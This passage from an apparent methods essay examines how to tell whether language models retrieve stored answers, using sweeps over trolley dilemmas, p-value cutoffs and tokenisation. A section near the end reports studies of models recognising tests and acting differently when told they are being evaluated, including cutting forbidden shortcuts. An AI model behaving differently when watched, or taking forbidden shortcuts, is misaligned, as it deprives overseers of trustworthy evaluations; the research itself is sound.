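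Refusals do not explain everything. The described prompt also asks "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o never refused it, so asking for advice is not enough to cause refusals. Even if all 69 unclear answers had been "yes", the rate for the named prompt would have reached only 83%, because 17 answers were a plain "no". With "Should you", the model almost always answered, and mostly said no. In some replies to the original prompt, the model asked for details that the described prompt supplies. The original prompt also asked for the number of deaths, unlike the described and permissibility prompts as printed. Because the wordings differ in several ways at once, the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

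Refusals could account for the whole change in o3-mini's "yes" rate on the footbridge dilemma. The model refused 86 times out of 100 when the prompt named the dilemma, and never when the prompt described it. If it had always answered the named prompt, its "yes" rate could have been anything from 2% to 88%, a range that includes its 71% rate on the described prompt.

A refusal can be a stock response too. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), which mainly studies the internals of a small open model, reports that the model answered two different trolley prompts with the same sentence about there being no one "right" answer. If GPT-4o's evasions were like this, the name was triggering a stored way of avoiding the question, and the evasions are weak evidence of how GPT-4o reaches a verdict when it gives one.

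Himmelreich also got different results from the same prompt on different days. On 5 March 2026, GPT-4o said yes to the original switch prompt in 30.3% of 1,000 answers. On 14 March, it said yes in 14% of 100 answers, although OpenAI's system reported the same model version. Within the first session, the rate stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the answers. He suspects a change in the software around the model, such as a safety filter, but he had not recorded the identifier that might have revealed one. If a tester ran a 49% prompt on the first date and a 50% prompt on the second, this drift alone could produce a jump of 16 percentage points.

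GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" to nearly every version of the switch dilemma. When Himmelreich used a prompt in which "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, the model still answered "yes" 91% of the time. Its high utilitarian score on the switch may therefore reflect a bias toward the word "yes" more than one toward saving five people.

### Separating the answer word from the judgment

Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, developed a way to measure such preferences. Cheung, Maier and Lieder had found that irrelevant features of a yes-or-no question shift models' verdicts on moral dilemmas much more than they shift people's. In the usual wording, "answer yes or no", "no" is both the last option and the negative verdict, so a model may favour it because of the word itself, its position or the verdict it expresses. Huang separated these causes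 by switching the question between "approve" and "oppose", reversing the order of the options, and replacing "yes" and "no" with arbitrary labels.

Huang also needed a measure of each model's opinion that did not depend on these words. The models rated 20 dilemmas in several wordings, on scales of 0 to 10 and 0 to 100 that ran in both directions. They rated both the action and its opposite. The combined ratings give a stance, θ, from −1 (follow the rule against harm) to +1 (make the sacrifice). For the leading models, θ typically varied by 0.12 to 0.21 across equivalent forms of the question. For one small open model, it varied by 0.40 when the model answered without reasoning.

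A formula links the stance to the yes-or-no answers. For two forms of a question that push the answer in opposite directions, the rates of endorsing the action are

p₊ = L((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = L((θ − m)/s),

where L is the logistic function used earlier for response curves. The value m measures how far the wording shifts the model's position, and s measures how gradually its verdict changes with its stance. A small s means that the model goes from almost always rejecting an action to almost always endorsing it over a narrow range of θ.

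Suppose m is 0.2 and s is 0.1. On a dilemma where θ is 0.05, the model endorses the action 92% of the time in one form and 18% in the other. On a dilemma where θ is 0.8, it endorses the action more than 99% of the time in both. The wording has the same influence in both dilemmas, but it noticeably changes the model's answers only when the model is nearly undecided. A model that always pulls the lever in the switch dilemma may therefore still be sensitive to wording.

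In Huang's data, three models showed almost no average bias, for different reasons. GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning off, was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and its choices still hardly changed, so it was robust. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and the fit suggested two large biases in opposite directions. Claude Opus 5, at its highest reasoning setting, was so decisive (s = 0.03) that the data could not show whether it was robust.

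In the first round of tests, only Anthropic's Claude models showed a substantial pull towards "no". Claude Haiku's pull was −0.86 (0 means no pull), with −0.33 from the order of the options and −0.53 from the word itself. Tests with arbitrary labels found that none of the leading models in that round favoured the negative verdict itself. A later round with newer models found exceptions. GPT-5.6 Luna had a pull of 0.42 tied to the verdict, which fell to 0.22 as its reasoning effort rose. Comparing only the two forms of the yes-or-no question would have missed this, because the result of that comparison stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every effort setting.

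Huang treats the agreement between ratings as evidence that the leading models have a real internal scale, since there is no other obvious reason for ratings from separate conversations to agree. But a model that had stored a verdict along with a famous story would also give the same verdict however the tester phrased the question. Huang kept the text of every dilemma fixed and accepts that the models may have seen the material in training. The results therefore show that a judgment can stay stable when the question changes, but not whether the model computes it from the facts of the story.

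The study also suggests a better way to collect answers in a sweep. Huang let models say in their own words what they would do, then had two other models classify the replies. About 97.5% of 23,035 replies committed to a course of action, and the two classifiers never assigned opposite choices to the same reply. Because the prompt lists no answer options, this method avoids biases towards their order or labels.

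### Other changes of wording, and extended reasoning

Rewording a dilemma without changing the form of the question usually matters less. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five recent models ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios. With reasoning on or off, each model gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine pairs. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that surface edits had limited effects. Changing the point of view, or asking for the explanation before the verdict, shifted blame more, mostly in borderline cases. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that distractors affected GPT-4.1 less than the smaller models it tested.

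These results predict where false jumps will be most common in a sweep. If a model is undecided near 50%, small differences between prompts can change its answers a lot there but hardly at all elsewhere. This is another reason to use the same wordings at every value.

Reasoning at length rarely changed the verdicts in Madur's main test, which compared five models with reasoning on and off across 100 scenarios. The majority verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes may be noise, since each majority came from three answers to the same question, and those sometimes disagreed. With reasoning off, the models disagreed with one another on 21 scenarios. On those, reasoning raised the average number of model pairs that agreed from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten, but the increase was not statistically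 significant after correction for multiple tests.

The models changed the ethical theory they cited for their verdict in 9% to 19% of scenarios, more often than they changed the verdict itself. That would fit a model that produces the verdict first and the justification afterwards. The evidence is weak, because the cited theory also changed between repeated runs with the same settings, in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios.

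In Huang's tests, reasoning usually reduced the large wording effects, but not all of them. At its maximum reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost stopped favouring options by position but still favoured a particular word. The two reasoning models Himmelreich tested gave consistent answers across wordings of the switch dilemma, but their answers to the footbridge dilemma varied widely.

A model may reason very little even with reasoning turned on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per question in Madur's study, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5. In Huang's study, it used none in 96.5% of calls at a low effort setting. A tester who wants to know whether a jump persists when the model reasons should therefore record how many reasoning tokens the model used at each value.

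### Numbers of lives and degrees of harm

All of Himmelreich's prompts set five lives against one. He worries that the models have a utilitarian default, which would not respond to the features of the case, but testing for this default requires prompts with different numbers of lives.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, came closest to testing models across a full range of numbers of lives. In nine dilemmas, they varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost through seven values, from 1:10 to 10:1. Six models that accept both text and images had to answer yes or no. When the dilemmas were given as text, most models' rates of choosing to act followed an S-shaped curve as the ratio rose. Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10% of the time when acting would save one and kill ten, and about 60% of the time when it would save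 ten and kill one. When the dilemmas were given as pictures, many of the curves flattened, and Llama's rate stayed between 30% and 35%.

The text results are evidence against the idea that these models repeat one verdict for each type of dilemma, but they do not show that any single judgment changes gradually. Yang and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so each prompt produced one fixed answer, and they averaged over many prompts. If a model switches abruptly at 2:1 in one dilemma and at 5:1 in another, the average will still rise smoothly.

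Their test also could not detect a special response to five lives, because the ratios on either side of 5:1 were 2:1 and 10:1, much too far away to serve as matched neighbours. The 5:1 group mixed different numbers, such as five against one and ten against two, which a reanalysis could compare. A model that goes by the ratio should treat those two cases alike, whereas a model with a stored trolley verdict might respond differently to the famous five against one.

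Earlier work has similar gaps. Several studies adapted the Moral Machine, a large online experiment in which people chose whom a driverless car should spare. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) reported how much each additional character raised a model's chance of sparing a group. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), each side had one to five people, so the study did not test any number above five. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) includes a dilemma with five people on one track and four on the other, but as part of a varied set rather than a series.

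Larger numbers appear in *Utility Engineering* (2025), which estimated how models value different quantities of a good, including lives in various countries. For each good, it fitted a curve in which value depends on the logarithm of the quantity, so going from 5 lives to 10 adds as much value as going from 50 to 100. Such a curve is always smooth, so the method would treat an unusual response to exactly 100 lives as error.

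Severity of harm can also vary while the number of people stays fixed. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models whether someone who witnesses a crime should report it. The assault examples ranged from a shove in a hallway to a beating that causes fractures. In all six models, answers in favour of reporting became more common as the crime became more serious, as is sensible, and less common when the culprit was a friend or relative. But the four levels of severity were described only in words, and there is no way to tell whether the step from a shove to a bruise is as large as the step from visible injuries to fractures. A large change in the answers between two levels might therefore just mean that the levels are far apart.

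Abrupt changes would not be surprising, because people can show them too. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) put people in a virtual car and let them sacrifice themselves to save others on the road. Of six statistical models fitted to the choices, one with a fixed threshold for the number of people at risk did much better than the rest. About half the participants were already willing to die for one other person, so the threshold describes the group and not each individual. Still, an abrupt change in a language model's answers as the number of lives changes might come from a similar rule.

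### A sweep over lives saved

No published experiment seems to vary the number of lives in small steps and check for jumps at salient values. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. The tester would keep the number of lives lost at one and vary the number saved, using at least 4, 5, 6, 9, 10, 11, 99, 100 and 101. Five is salient because of the trolley problem, and 10 and 100 are salient because they are round numbers.

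Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so the evidence for retrieval has to come from inconsistent answers to nearly identical cases. Refusing to push anyone, however many people it would save, is a coherent policy, and so is pushing to save six people but not five. It is much harder to defend pushing to save four, refusing to push to save five, and pushing again to save six.

On almost any moral view, saving an extra person never weakens the case for acting, so the curve should never fall as the number of lives rises. A step upwards is compatible with this rule, but a spike in either direction breaks it, because the curve has to fall on one side of the spike. The tester can therefore recognise a reliable fall between two neighbouring values as inconsistent without knowing the exact shape of the curve or deciding whether pushing someone off a bridge is right.

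The choice of dilemma also matters. Most of Himmelreich's models already pulled the switch lever almost every time to save five, so the rate has little room to rise, and under Huang's formula small influences would be invisible there. The footbridge is a better choice for a model that is divided about it, as o3-mini was. For a model that never pushes, the tester could use a milder sacrifice, such as a serious injury to one person.

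The next table uses invented percentages of "push" answers to show what different accounts predict for the footbridge dilemma. In the first row, the log-odds of pushing are −1 + 0.5 × ln(N), where N is the number of lives saved.

| How the model responds | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 99 | 100 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs lives gradually | 42 | 45 | 47 | 52 | 54 | 55 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
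| Pushes only to save ten or more | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Stored verdict tied to five lives | 42 | 10 | 47 | 52 | 54 | 55 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| Special response to round numbers | 42 | 45 | 47 | 52 | 75 | 55 | 79 | 95 | 79 |
| Stored verdict for the whole story | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The dip at five follows from the usual verdict on the footbridge case, which is not to push. Retrieval tied to the round numbers 10 and 100 could produce either peaks or dips, because no famous footbridge case has that many people on the track. A model that weighs lives should barely change its answer between 99 and 101 people, a difference of only 2%. A jump there is therefore easier to recognise than one at five, where a single life makes a real difference.

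A second story with the same structure but no trolley would help to identify the source of a jump. It could describe a mining accident in which someone can save a group only by pushing one worker into the path of a runaway cart, though its resemblance to the footbridge story may still affect a model's answers. If the dip at five appears only in the footbridge story, the trolley template is the likely source. If both stories show peaks at 10 and 100, the model is probably responding to round numbers in general.

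The test needs at least nine values. Two neighbours on each side of the three salient values would bring the total to 15, before the tester adds placebo values or another round number such as 50. Detecting a jump of 10 percentage points takes about 300 answers per value, as noted earlier, so 15 values would take about 4,500 answers. The tester should collect them all in the same session, in case the model drifts as GPT-4o did.

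A flat curve would be the hardest result to interpret. It could come from a stored verdict that the model gives whatever the numbers are, or from a firm principle against using a person as a means, which makes the numbers irrelevant. An altered twin, like the riddles with the trick removed, can help tell these apart. In the switch dilemma, the tester could put one person on the main track and five on the side track, so that pulling the lever kills five to save one. Someone who counts lives would leave the lever alone, and so would someone who objects to killing. A model that still pulls it is probably either giving the answer to the familiar version or biased towards the word "yes". The tester can check for this bias by asking the model to answer in its own words.

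## Other causes of a jump and how to rule them out

A model that works out every answer from the facts can still show a jump at 18, 50% or 100. Most causes of a jump other than retrieval have effects that retrieval does not, and a tester can usually check for those effects by changing one feature of the prompt.

### Legal ages, majorities and stated rules

Suppose a tester asks an AI whether an English shop should sell beer to a customer, and varies the customer's age from 14 to 22. The rate of "yes" answers should jump at 18, because that is the legal age for buying alcohol. The number 18 is also familiar partly because of laws like this one, so the familiarity and the jump have a common cause.

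Real rules usually produce steps, but a few produce spikes. For example, a committee that splits 50–50 needs someone to break the tie, so a sensible model would suggest asking the chair only at 50%. A spike at 50% is therefore unremarkable in a question about voting, but much more suspicious in the flood prompt, where nothing happens at 50%.

A tester can distinguish a jump caused by a real rule from one caused by retrieval by changing the rule's threshold. For example, the prompt might describe an invented country where the legal age for buying beer is 20. If the model applies the stated rule, its answers will jump at 20, but if it reproduces the familiar answer, they will still jump at 18. Smaller jumps at both ages would suggest that the familiar rule still has some influence despite the prompt.

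### The 0.05 convention in people

People sometimes treat a convention as a real threshold. The best-studied case is the p-value cutoff of 0.05, below which researchers usually call a result "statistically significant". McShane, Gal and colleagues (2018), in *Abandon Statistical Significance*, object that this cutoff is arbitrary, and that in many fields a result must still meet it before anyone considers the study's design or the other evidence.

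In the 1960s, the psychologists Rosenthal and Gaito studied 19 researchers and described a sudden loss of confidence when p-values were just above 0.05, which they called the cliff effect. *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (Helske et al., 2020) measured the effect in 113 researchers from several fields. Participants moved a slider from 0 to 1 to rate their confidence that a medicine increased body weight. Between p-values of 0.04 and 0.06, average confidence fell by 0.19 when they read the results as text and by 0.23 when they saw a standard plot of the confidence interval. The fall was between 0.10 and 0.13 when the plots used gradual shading to show uncertainty.

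The changes behind these averages varied widely between people. With text, the middle 95% of individual changes ranged from a rise of 0.19 to a fall of 0.72. An average fall of 0.19 could come from a few researchers who have a hard cutoff and many who have none, just as a model's average jump can come from two of four wordings.

People seem to learn the cliff at p = 0.05. Rao, Bye and Varma (2024), in *The psychological reality of the learned “p < .05” boundary*, showed people pairs of p-values and asked whether each pair was "similar" or "different". Some pairs crossed 0.05, such as 0.043 and 0.057. Others were equally far apart but crossed another hundredth, such as 0.023 and 0.037, and served as controls, like placebo values in a sweep. Psychology graduate students were 1.8 times as likely to answer "different" when a pair crossed 0.05. Among undergraduates the ratio was 1.07, too close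 to 1 to count as an effect.

### The same convention in language models

McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, put similar questions to twelve chat models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and later to o3-mini. In one question, 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B. The models had to say whether a new patient would be more likely to recover on A, with "it cannot be determined" as one option.

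If nothing else is known about the drugs, the probability that A is really better is 1 − p/2. That is 97.55% at a p-value of 0.049 and 97.45% at 0.051, so a model that based its answer on the strength of the evidence would hardly change it. The table shows how many times out of 100 some of the models chose A.

| Model | p = 0.01 | p = 0.049 | p = 0.051 | p = 0.099 | p = 0.101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
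| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 31 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100 | 100 | 99 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The drops are steps, since no model's rate recovers at higher p-values. The researchers did not test 0.05 itself, so they could not have found a spike there. A step fits a simple rule, "trust only significant results", but a stock phrase about results that are "not significant" would produce the same step. GPT-4o cited the 5% level when asked to explain its answers on either side of it, which is consistent with both causes.

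Better evidence comes from a question in which patients in group A lived 8.2 months on average and those in group B lived 7.5. The models had to choose the statement that summarised the results. The p-value is irrelevant, because 8.2 is greater than 7.5 regardless. When each option began with "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study", Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right every time at all five p-values. Without those words, it was right 100 times out of 100 at a p-value of 0.049 and never at 0.051.

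The model could clearly compare the two averages, so something about the p-value kept it from doing so in the shorter version. That looks more like a habitual response than a calculation. But the shorter options are easier to misread as claims about patients in general, and a model that misread them might then have applied its significance rule consistently.

Telling a model to ignore the convention was a poor control. McShane and colleagues added to the prompt a principle from the American Statistical Association that warns against basing conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. On the drug question at 0.051, GPT-4o's score fell from 31 to 10. Claude 3 Haiku, which had shown no step before, fell from 100 to 17. The researchers suspect that the warning drew more attention to the threshold.

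A better test would move the convention, as with the drinking age. The tester can state in the prompt that researchers in this field use a cutoff of 0.03, then check whether the step moves there. The tester can also replace the p-value with the probability that A is better, 97.55% or 97.45%. If the step then disappears, the model was responding to which side of 0.05 the p-value was on, not to the strength of the evidence. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so a test of current models would first need to check whether the step is still there.

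### Biases learned from people

McShane and colleagues suggest that models make this mistake because they learn from text written by people who make it. If so, a model may have learned the cliff effect as a general policy. It would apply the same cutoff to drugs, fertilisers and teaching methods, working from the p-value each time. The policy is bad, but it is still computed in the sense used here.

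The tester can check for a general bias by repeating the sweep with unfamiliar details, such as an invented crop disease or an unusual unit of measurement. A general bias should produce a jump of about the same size, while a response stored with a particular kind of text should weaken as the text becomes less familiar.

Running the same prompts on people can also help show where a jump comes from. If people show no jump, the model is less likely to have picked it up from human judgment. People do not always show one. The online workers in the experiment by Dube and colleagues showed no jump at 10 cents. Models also do not copy people exactly. In the survival question, the words about "this particular study" greatly changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers but had made little difference to researchers in earlier studies.

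There is no sharp boundary between a learned bias and a stored response, because training put both into the weights. The distinction is still useful because a tester who knows that a bias is general can predict what the model will do with a new topic.

### Certainty at 0% and 100%

People give special weight to certainty. Many will pay more to raise their chance of winning a prize from 99% to 100% than to raise it from 50% to 51%, although both changes add one percentage point. Prospect theory captures this by replacing each probability p with a decision weight. A common formula is

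w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who developed the theory, estimated γ at 0.61 for gains. With that value, moving from 50% to 51% adds 0.005 to the weight, from 98% to 99% adds 0.041, and from 99% to 100% adds 0.088. The last percentage point adds about 17 times as much weight as one in the middle. A model that had learned to choose as people do would therefore show a sharp change at 100%, which is also a very familiar number. Because probabilities stop at 100%, we can't test higher values to see whether the change is a spike or a step.

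The tester can separate the number from the certainty by using phrases that contain only one of them. "100 of the 1,000 tickets win" includes the number 100 but makes nothing certain, while "every ticket wins" makes winning certain without using the number. A jump caused by certainty should appear with the second phrase and not the first. A simpler option is to leave 0% and 100% out of any test for round numbers. The formula gives a smooth curve between them, so it cannot explain a spike at 50% or 90%.

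### "100 people" and "103 people"

In ordinary speech, "100 people" often means roughly 100, whereas "103 people" sounds like an exact count, so a reader may have good reason to treat the two numbers differently.

Suppose a caretaker tells a fire crew how many people were in a building, and the crew has counted 97 outside. If the caretaker says 99 or 101, two or four people are probably missing. If the caretaker says 100, the number may be a guess, and perhaps everyone is out. A model that interprets the caretaker's statement as people do might recommend a search slightly less often at 100 than at 99 or 101. This would produce a downward spike at a salient value without any stored response.

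Something similar could happen in the flood prompt, because people also say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that nobody knows. A cautious model might treat a 50% chance as a sign of ignorance and 49% as an actual estimate, and so avoid the gamble only at 50%. That would produce the spike in the original example. A rough reading of "100 people" would matter little, because if the phrase covers anything from 90 to 110, the average is still about 100.

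To test whether the spike occurs because round numbers are read as approximate, give each number an exact source. The fire prompt can include a sign-in register that lists 99, 100 or 101 names, and the flood prompt can include an engineers' simulation that gave 49%, 50% or 51%. This keeps the familiar number but removes the reason to read it as approximate. A second test is to add "roughly" before every value, so that 99 and 101 become approximate too. If the spike appears in both versions, it probably has another cause.

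### Tokens and easy arithmetic

Tokenisers differ in how they split numbers. Some give each digit its own token. Others group up to three digits from the left, so 999 is one token, 1000 becomes 100 and 0, and 1001 becomes 100 and 1. With this grouping, a model's response might change between 999 and 1000 because one token has become two. Since 1001 also has two tokens, the grouping should produce a step that continues after 1000, and a spike at 1000 alone would need a different explanation.

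Some tokenisers, especially older ones, make retrieval harder to identify because they merge common strings into single tokens. A frequent number may then be one token while its neighbours are two, and this difference can create a spike at the same inputs where retrieval would.

Where the tokeniser is public, the tester can list the tokens in advance and choose neighbours that split in the same way. For example, 49, 50 and 51 split alike under both digit-by-digit and three-digit grouping. When no such neighbours exist, the tester can write "1,000" instead of "1000", which changes the split but not the quantity. A jump that appears in only one of the two formats is probably related to the tokens. Spacing out the digits, as in "1 0 0 0", is less useful because it makes the number look unfamiliar, which could also remove a jump caused by retrieval.

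Familiar numbers can also be easier to calculate with. A model that answers without written steps may be more likely to get 50% of 90 (45) right than 49% of 90 (44.1). The tester can remove this advantage by stating the expected number of lives saved in every prompt.

Differences in difficulty have already complicated one well-known argument about reasoning. The GSM-Symbolic test rewrites school mathematics problems with new names and numbers, and some researchers took models' lower scores on the new versions as a sign that they were not really reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) found that the new versions also contained larger numbers. The share of numbers below a given size differed between the two sets by up to 12 percentage points. The reanalysis covered eight models and estimated the effect of number size separately from the effect of rewriting the question.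 Comparing a famous problem with a rewritten one can introduce the same kind of difference in difficulty, which a sweep mostly avoids by using close neighbours.

### Refusals and safety filters

A model may refuse to answer at certain inputs, or a separate safety filter may block its reply. GPT-4o's refusals on the trolley problem lowered its rate of "yes" answers. Changing a number in the prompt can also affect refusals. If a filter is stricter about violence involving children, a sweep over a character's age could show a sudden drop in refusals at 18.

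Counting refusals separately shows whether they account for a jump, but not why they cluster at that value. To find out, the tester can keep the numbers and replace the people in the flood with parcels. Safety training is unlikely to affect answers about lost parcels, so if the jump disappears, it probably came from refusals or caution about human lives. If it remains at 50%, it is more likely to come from the number itself. The best way to rule out filters outside the model is to run an openly available model on one's own computer, without such filters.

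A refusal can also be a sign that the model suspects it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously said they were being tested also refused more often.

### Recognising a test

The trolley problem is a famous test, so a model that recognises it might give the answer it predicts an examiner would want, and give a different answer to an unfamiliar story with the same structure. The difference would look like evidence of a stored verdict even if the model had not stored one.

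How often models mention being tested depends heavily on the material. In one set of safety tests, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, answering without reasoning, raised the possibility that it was being tested in 12.7% of cases. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its tasks, and notes that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

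Anthropic therefore also looks for signs of recognition in its models' internal activity. The forum writer cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

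Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study of open reasoning models in which voiced awareness of being tested had little effect on behaviour, and another in which it increased refusals by Kimi K2.5. It also describes a study of 37 open models, whose ability to detect tests depended mostly on the format of the prompt. If that is generally true, test recognition is a weak explanation for a spike at 50%, because a sweep uses the same format at 49% and 51%. It remains a serious explanation for differences in behaviour between a famous dilemma and a new one.

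Making the prompt more realistic is the obvious way to check whether a jump occurs because the model recognises a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a tool that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models considered that they might be in a test much less often in this setting than in an existing one. But rewriting the footbridge dilemma as a realistic railway dispatcher's log would also remove its familiar wording. If the usual verdict then disappeared, the tester could not tell whether the model had stopped recognising a test or stopped retrieving an answer.

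Announcing the test avoids this problem. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, then added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

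The same kind of line can go into half the prompts for the footbridge dilemma and half of those for the mining accident described earlier. The percentages of "push" answers below are invented.

| Explanation | Footbridge | Footbridge, announced as a test | Mine | Mine, announced as a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored verdict for the footbridge | 10 | 10 | 45 | 45 |
| Special behaviour in tests | 10 | 10 | 45 | 10 |

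The two explanations differ only in the last column. If announcing the test makes the model treat the mine like the footbridge, test recognition can explain the original difference. If the announcement changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because a model like Fable 5.1, which barely reacted to the announcement, might still respond to tests that it identifies for itself.

### Retrieval that leaves no jump

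All these causes can make a tester see retrieval where there is none. A tester can also easily miss retrieval, because a jump depends on how much retrieval changes between neighbouring inputs, not on how much there is.

Suppose a model gives its stored response in a share w of cases and computes an answer in the rest. If T is the rate of gambling under the stored response and C is the rate when the model computes, the observed rate at x is

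w(x) × T + (1 − w(x)) × C(x).

When C is about the same at 50% and at the neighbouring values, the size of the jump is (T − C) multiplied by the difference in w. Suppose T is 10% and C is 90%. A model that retrieves in 30% of cases at 50%, and never at 49% or 51%, gambles 66% of the time at 50% and 90% of the time at the neighbouring values, a jump of 24 points. Another model retrieves in 90% of cases at 50% and in 88% at the neighbouring values. It gambles 18% and 19.6% of the time, a jump of 1.6 points, which would take about 7,000 independent answers at each value to detect reliably. An ordinary sweep would probably not detect retrieval in the second model, even though it retrieves far more often than the first.

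There are several ways for w to change too little:

- Familiar values may be packed closely together. The numbers 4, 5 and 6 are all common, so a model may have stored responses for each of them.
- The influence of a stored response may fade gradually with distance from the familiar input. The curve then has a broad hump around 50%, and a flexible smooth curve will fit it without any spike term.
- One template may cover the whole range.

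Retrieval also produces no jump when T equals C, because the stored answer is then the one the model would have computed. Two effects can also cancel, for instance if a stored verdict raises the rate of gambling at 50% while refusals lower it.

An altered twin can detect these cases. For example, the flood prompt could be changed so that the sure plan saves 60 people instead of 34. With a 50% chance of success, the gamble saves 45 on average, so it is now clearly worse. Suppose this change lowers the rate of gambling by 80 points in an unfamiliar version of the problem but by only 8 in the original wording. If the stored response ignores the change, the fall should be (1 − w) × 80 points, which puts w at about 0.9. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the model computes equally well in both versions, but it does not require a jump.

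### How much the controls are worth

Some invented probabilities show what the controls can achieve. A tester starts with even odds that a model retrieves its answers at 50%. The chance of seeing a jump is 0.6 if it does and 0.2 if it does not. After a jump, the probability of retrieval is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.

Suppose the 0.2 consists of 0.08 for rules and conventions, 0.05 for loose readings of round numbers, 0.04 for tokens and easy arithmetic, and 0.03 for everything else. Ruling out only tokens and arithmetic lowers the total to 0.16 and raises the probability of retrieval to 79%. Controls that rule out most of the first three causes might lower the total to 0.05, and the probability of retrieval after a jump would then be 0.6 / 0.65, or 92%.

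The table adds two other cases and shows the probability of retrieval when no jump appears.

| Chance of a jump with retrieval | Chance of a jump without it | Retrieval, after a jump | Retrieval, after no jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 75% | 33% |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 92% | 30% |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 75% | 47% |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 95% | 10% |

In the third row, the controls have damaged the test. Rewriting the whole story, for example, might remove the rival causes but also make the input so unfamiliar that the model rarely retrieves anything. Both chances fall to a quarter of what they were, so a jump is no stronger evidence of retrieval than it was without controls.

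Ruling out other causes makes a jump more convincing evidence of retrieval but adds little to the evidence from a smooth curve, so the last column hardly changes between the first two rows. A smooth curve becomes strong evidence against retrieval only if the test would catch most cases of retrieval, as in the last row. The starting odds matter too. A tester who began by giving retrieval a 20% chance would need the good controls of the second row just to reach 75% after a jump.

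## Confirming retrieval from training data, model versions and internals

Controls can make retrieval the most likely cause of a jump, but only by ruling out other causes. The model's training text, earlier versions and internal activity can provide more direct evidence. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most work, and several need a model whose weights or training data are public.

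### Frequency in the training text

If retrieval causes jumps, they should be larger at values that are much more common than their neighbours. A tester can plot the size of each jump against the ratio of the value's frequency to its neighbour's. In the British National Corpus, this ratio is higher for 1,000 and 1,001 than for 100 and 101, but 100 is more common than 1,000. The jump should therefore be larger at 1,000 if relative frequency matters more, and at 100 if absolute frequency does.

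Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They gave GPT-J-6B, an open model trained on a public text collection called the Pile, questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" and counted how often each first number appeared in the Pile. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 35.9% of the products right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of first numbers than for the least common tenth, and over 20 points higher for 24 than for 23. For addition, where the model got 88.2% right, the gap was only 16.8 points. The gap vanished when the model converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, with eight examples in the prompt.

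Razeghi and colleagues found a correlation in GPT-J-6B, which is now a very weak model, and made no causal claim. Common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes sums easier. A tester can separate familiarity from roundness with a number such as 365, which is familiar but not round. A jump at 365 but not at 370 would suggest that familiarity matters more than roundness.

In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) extended the method from single numbers to pairs of phrases. They counted how often a phrase from a question and a phrase from its answer occurred in the same training document, then checked whether models assigned higher probability to the more common pairs. In the Pythia models, the relationship was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for the multiple-choice test MMLU, and not statistically significant for translation. It grew with model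 size only for trivia. A strong frequency effect on one kind of task is therefore little reason to expect a strong effect on another.

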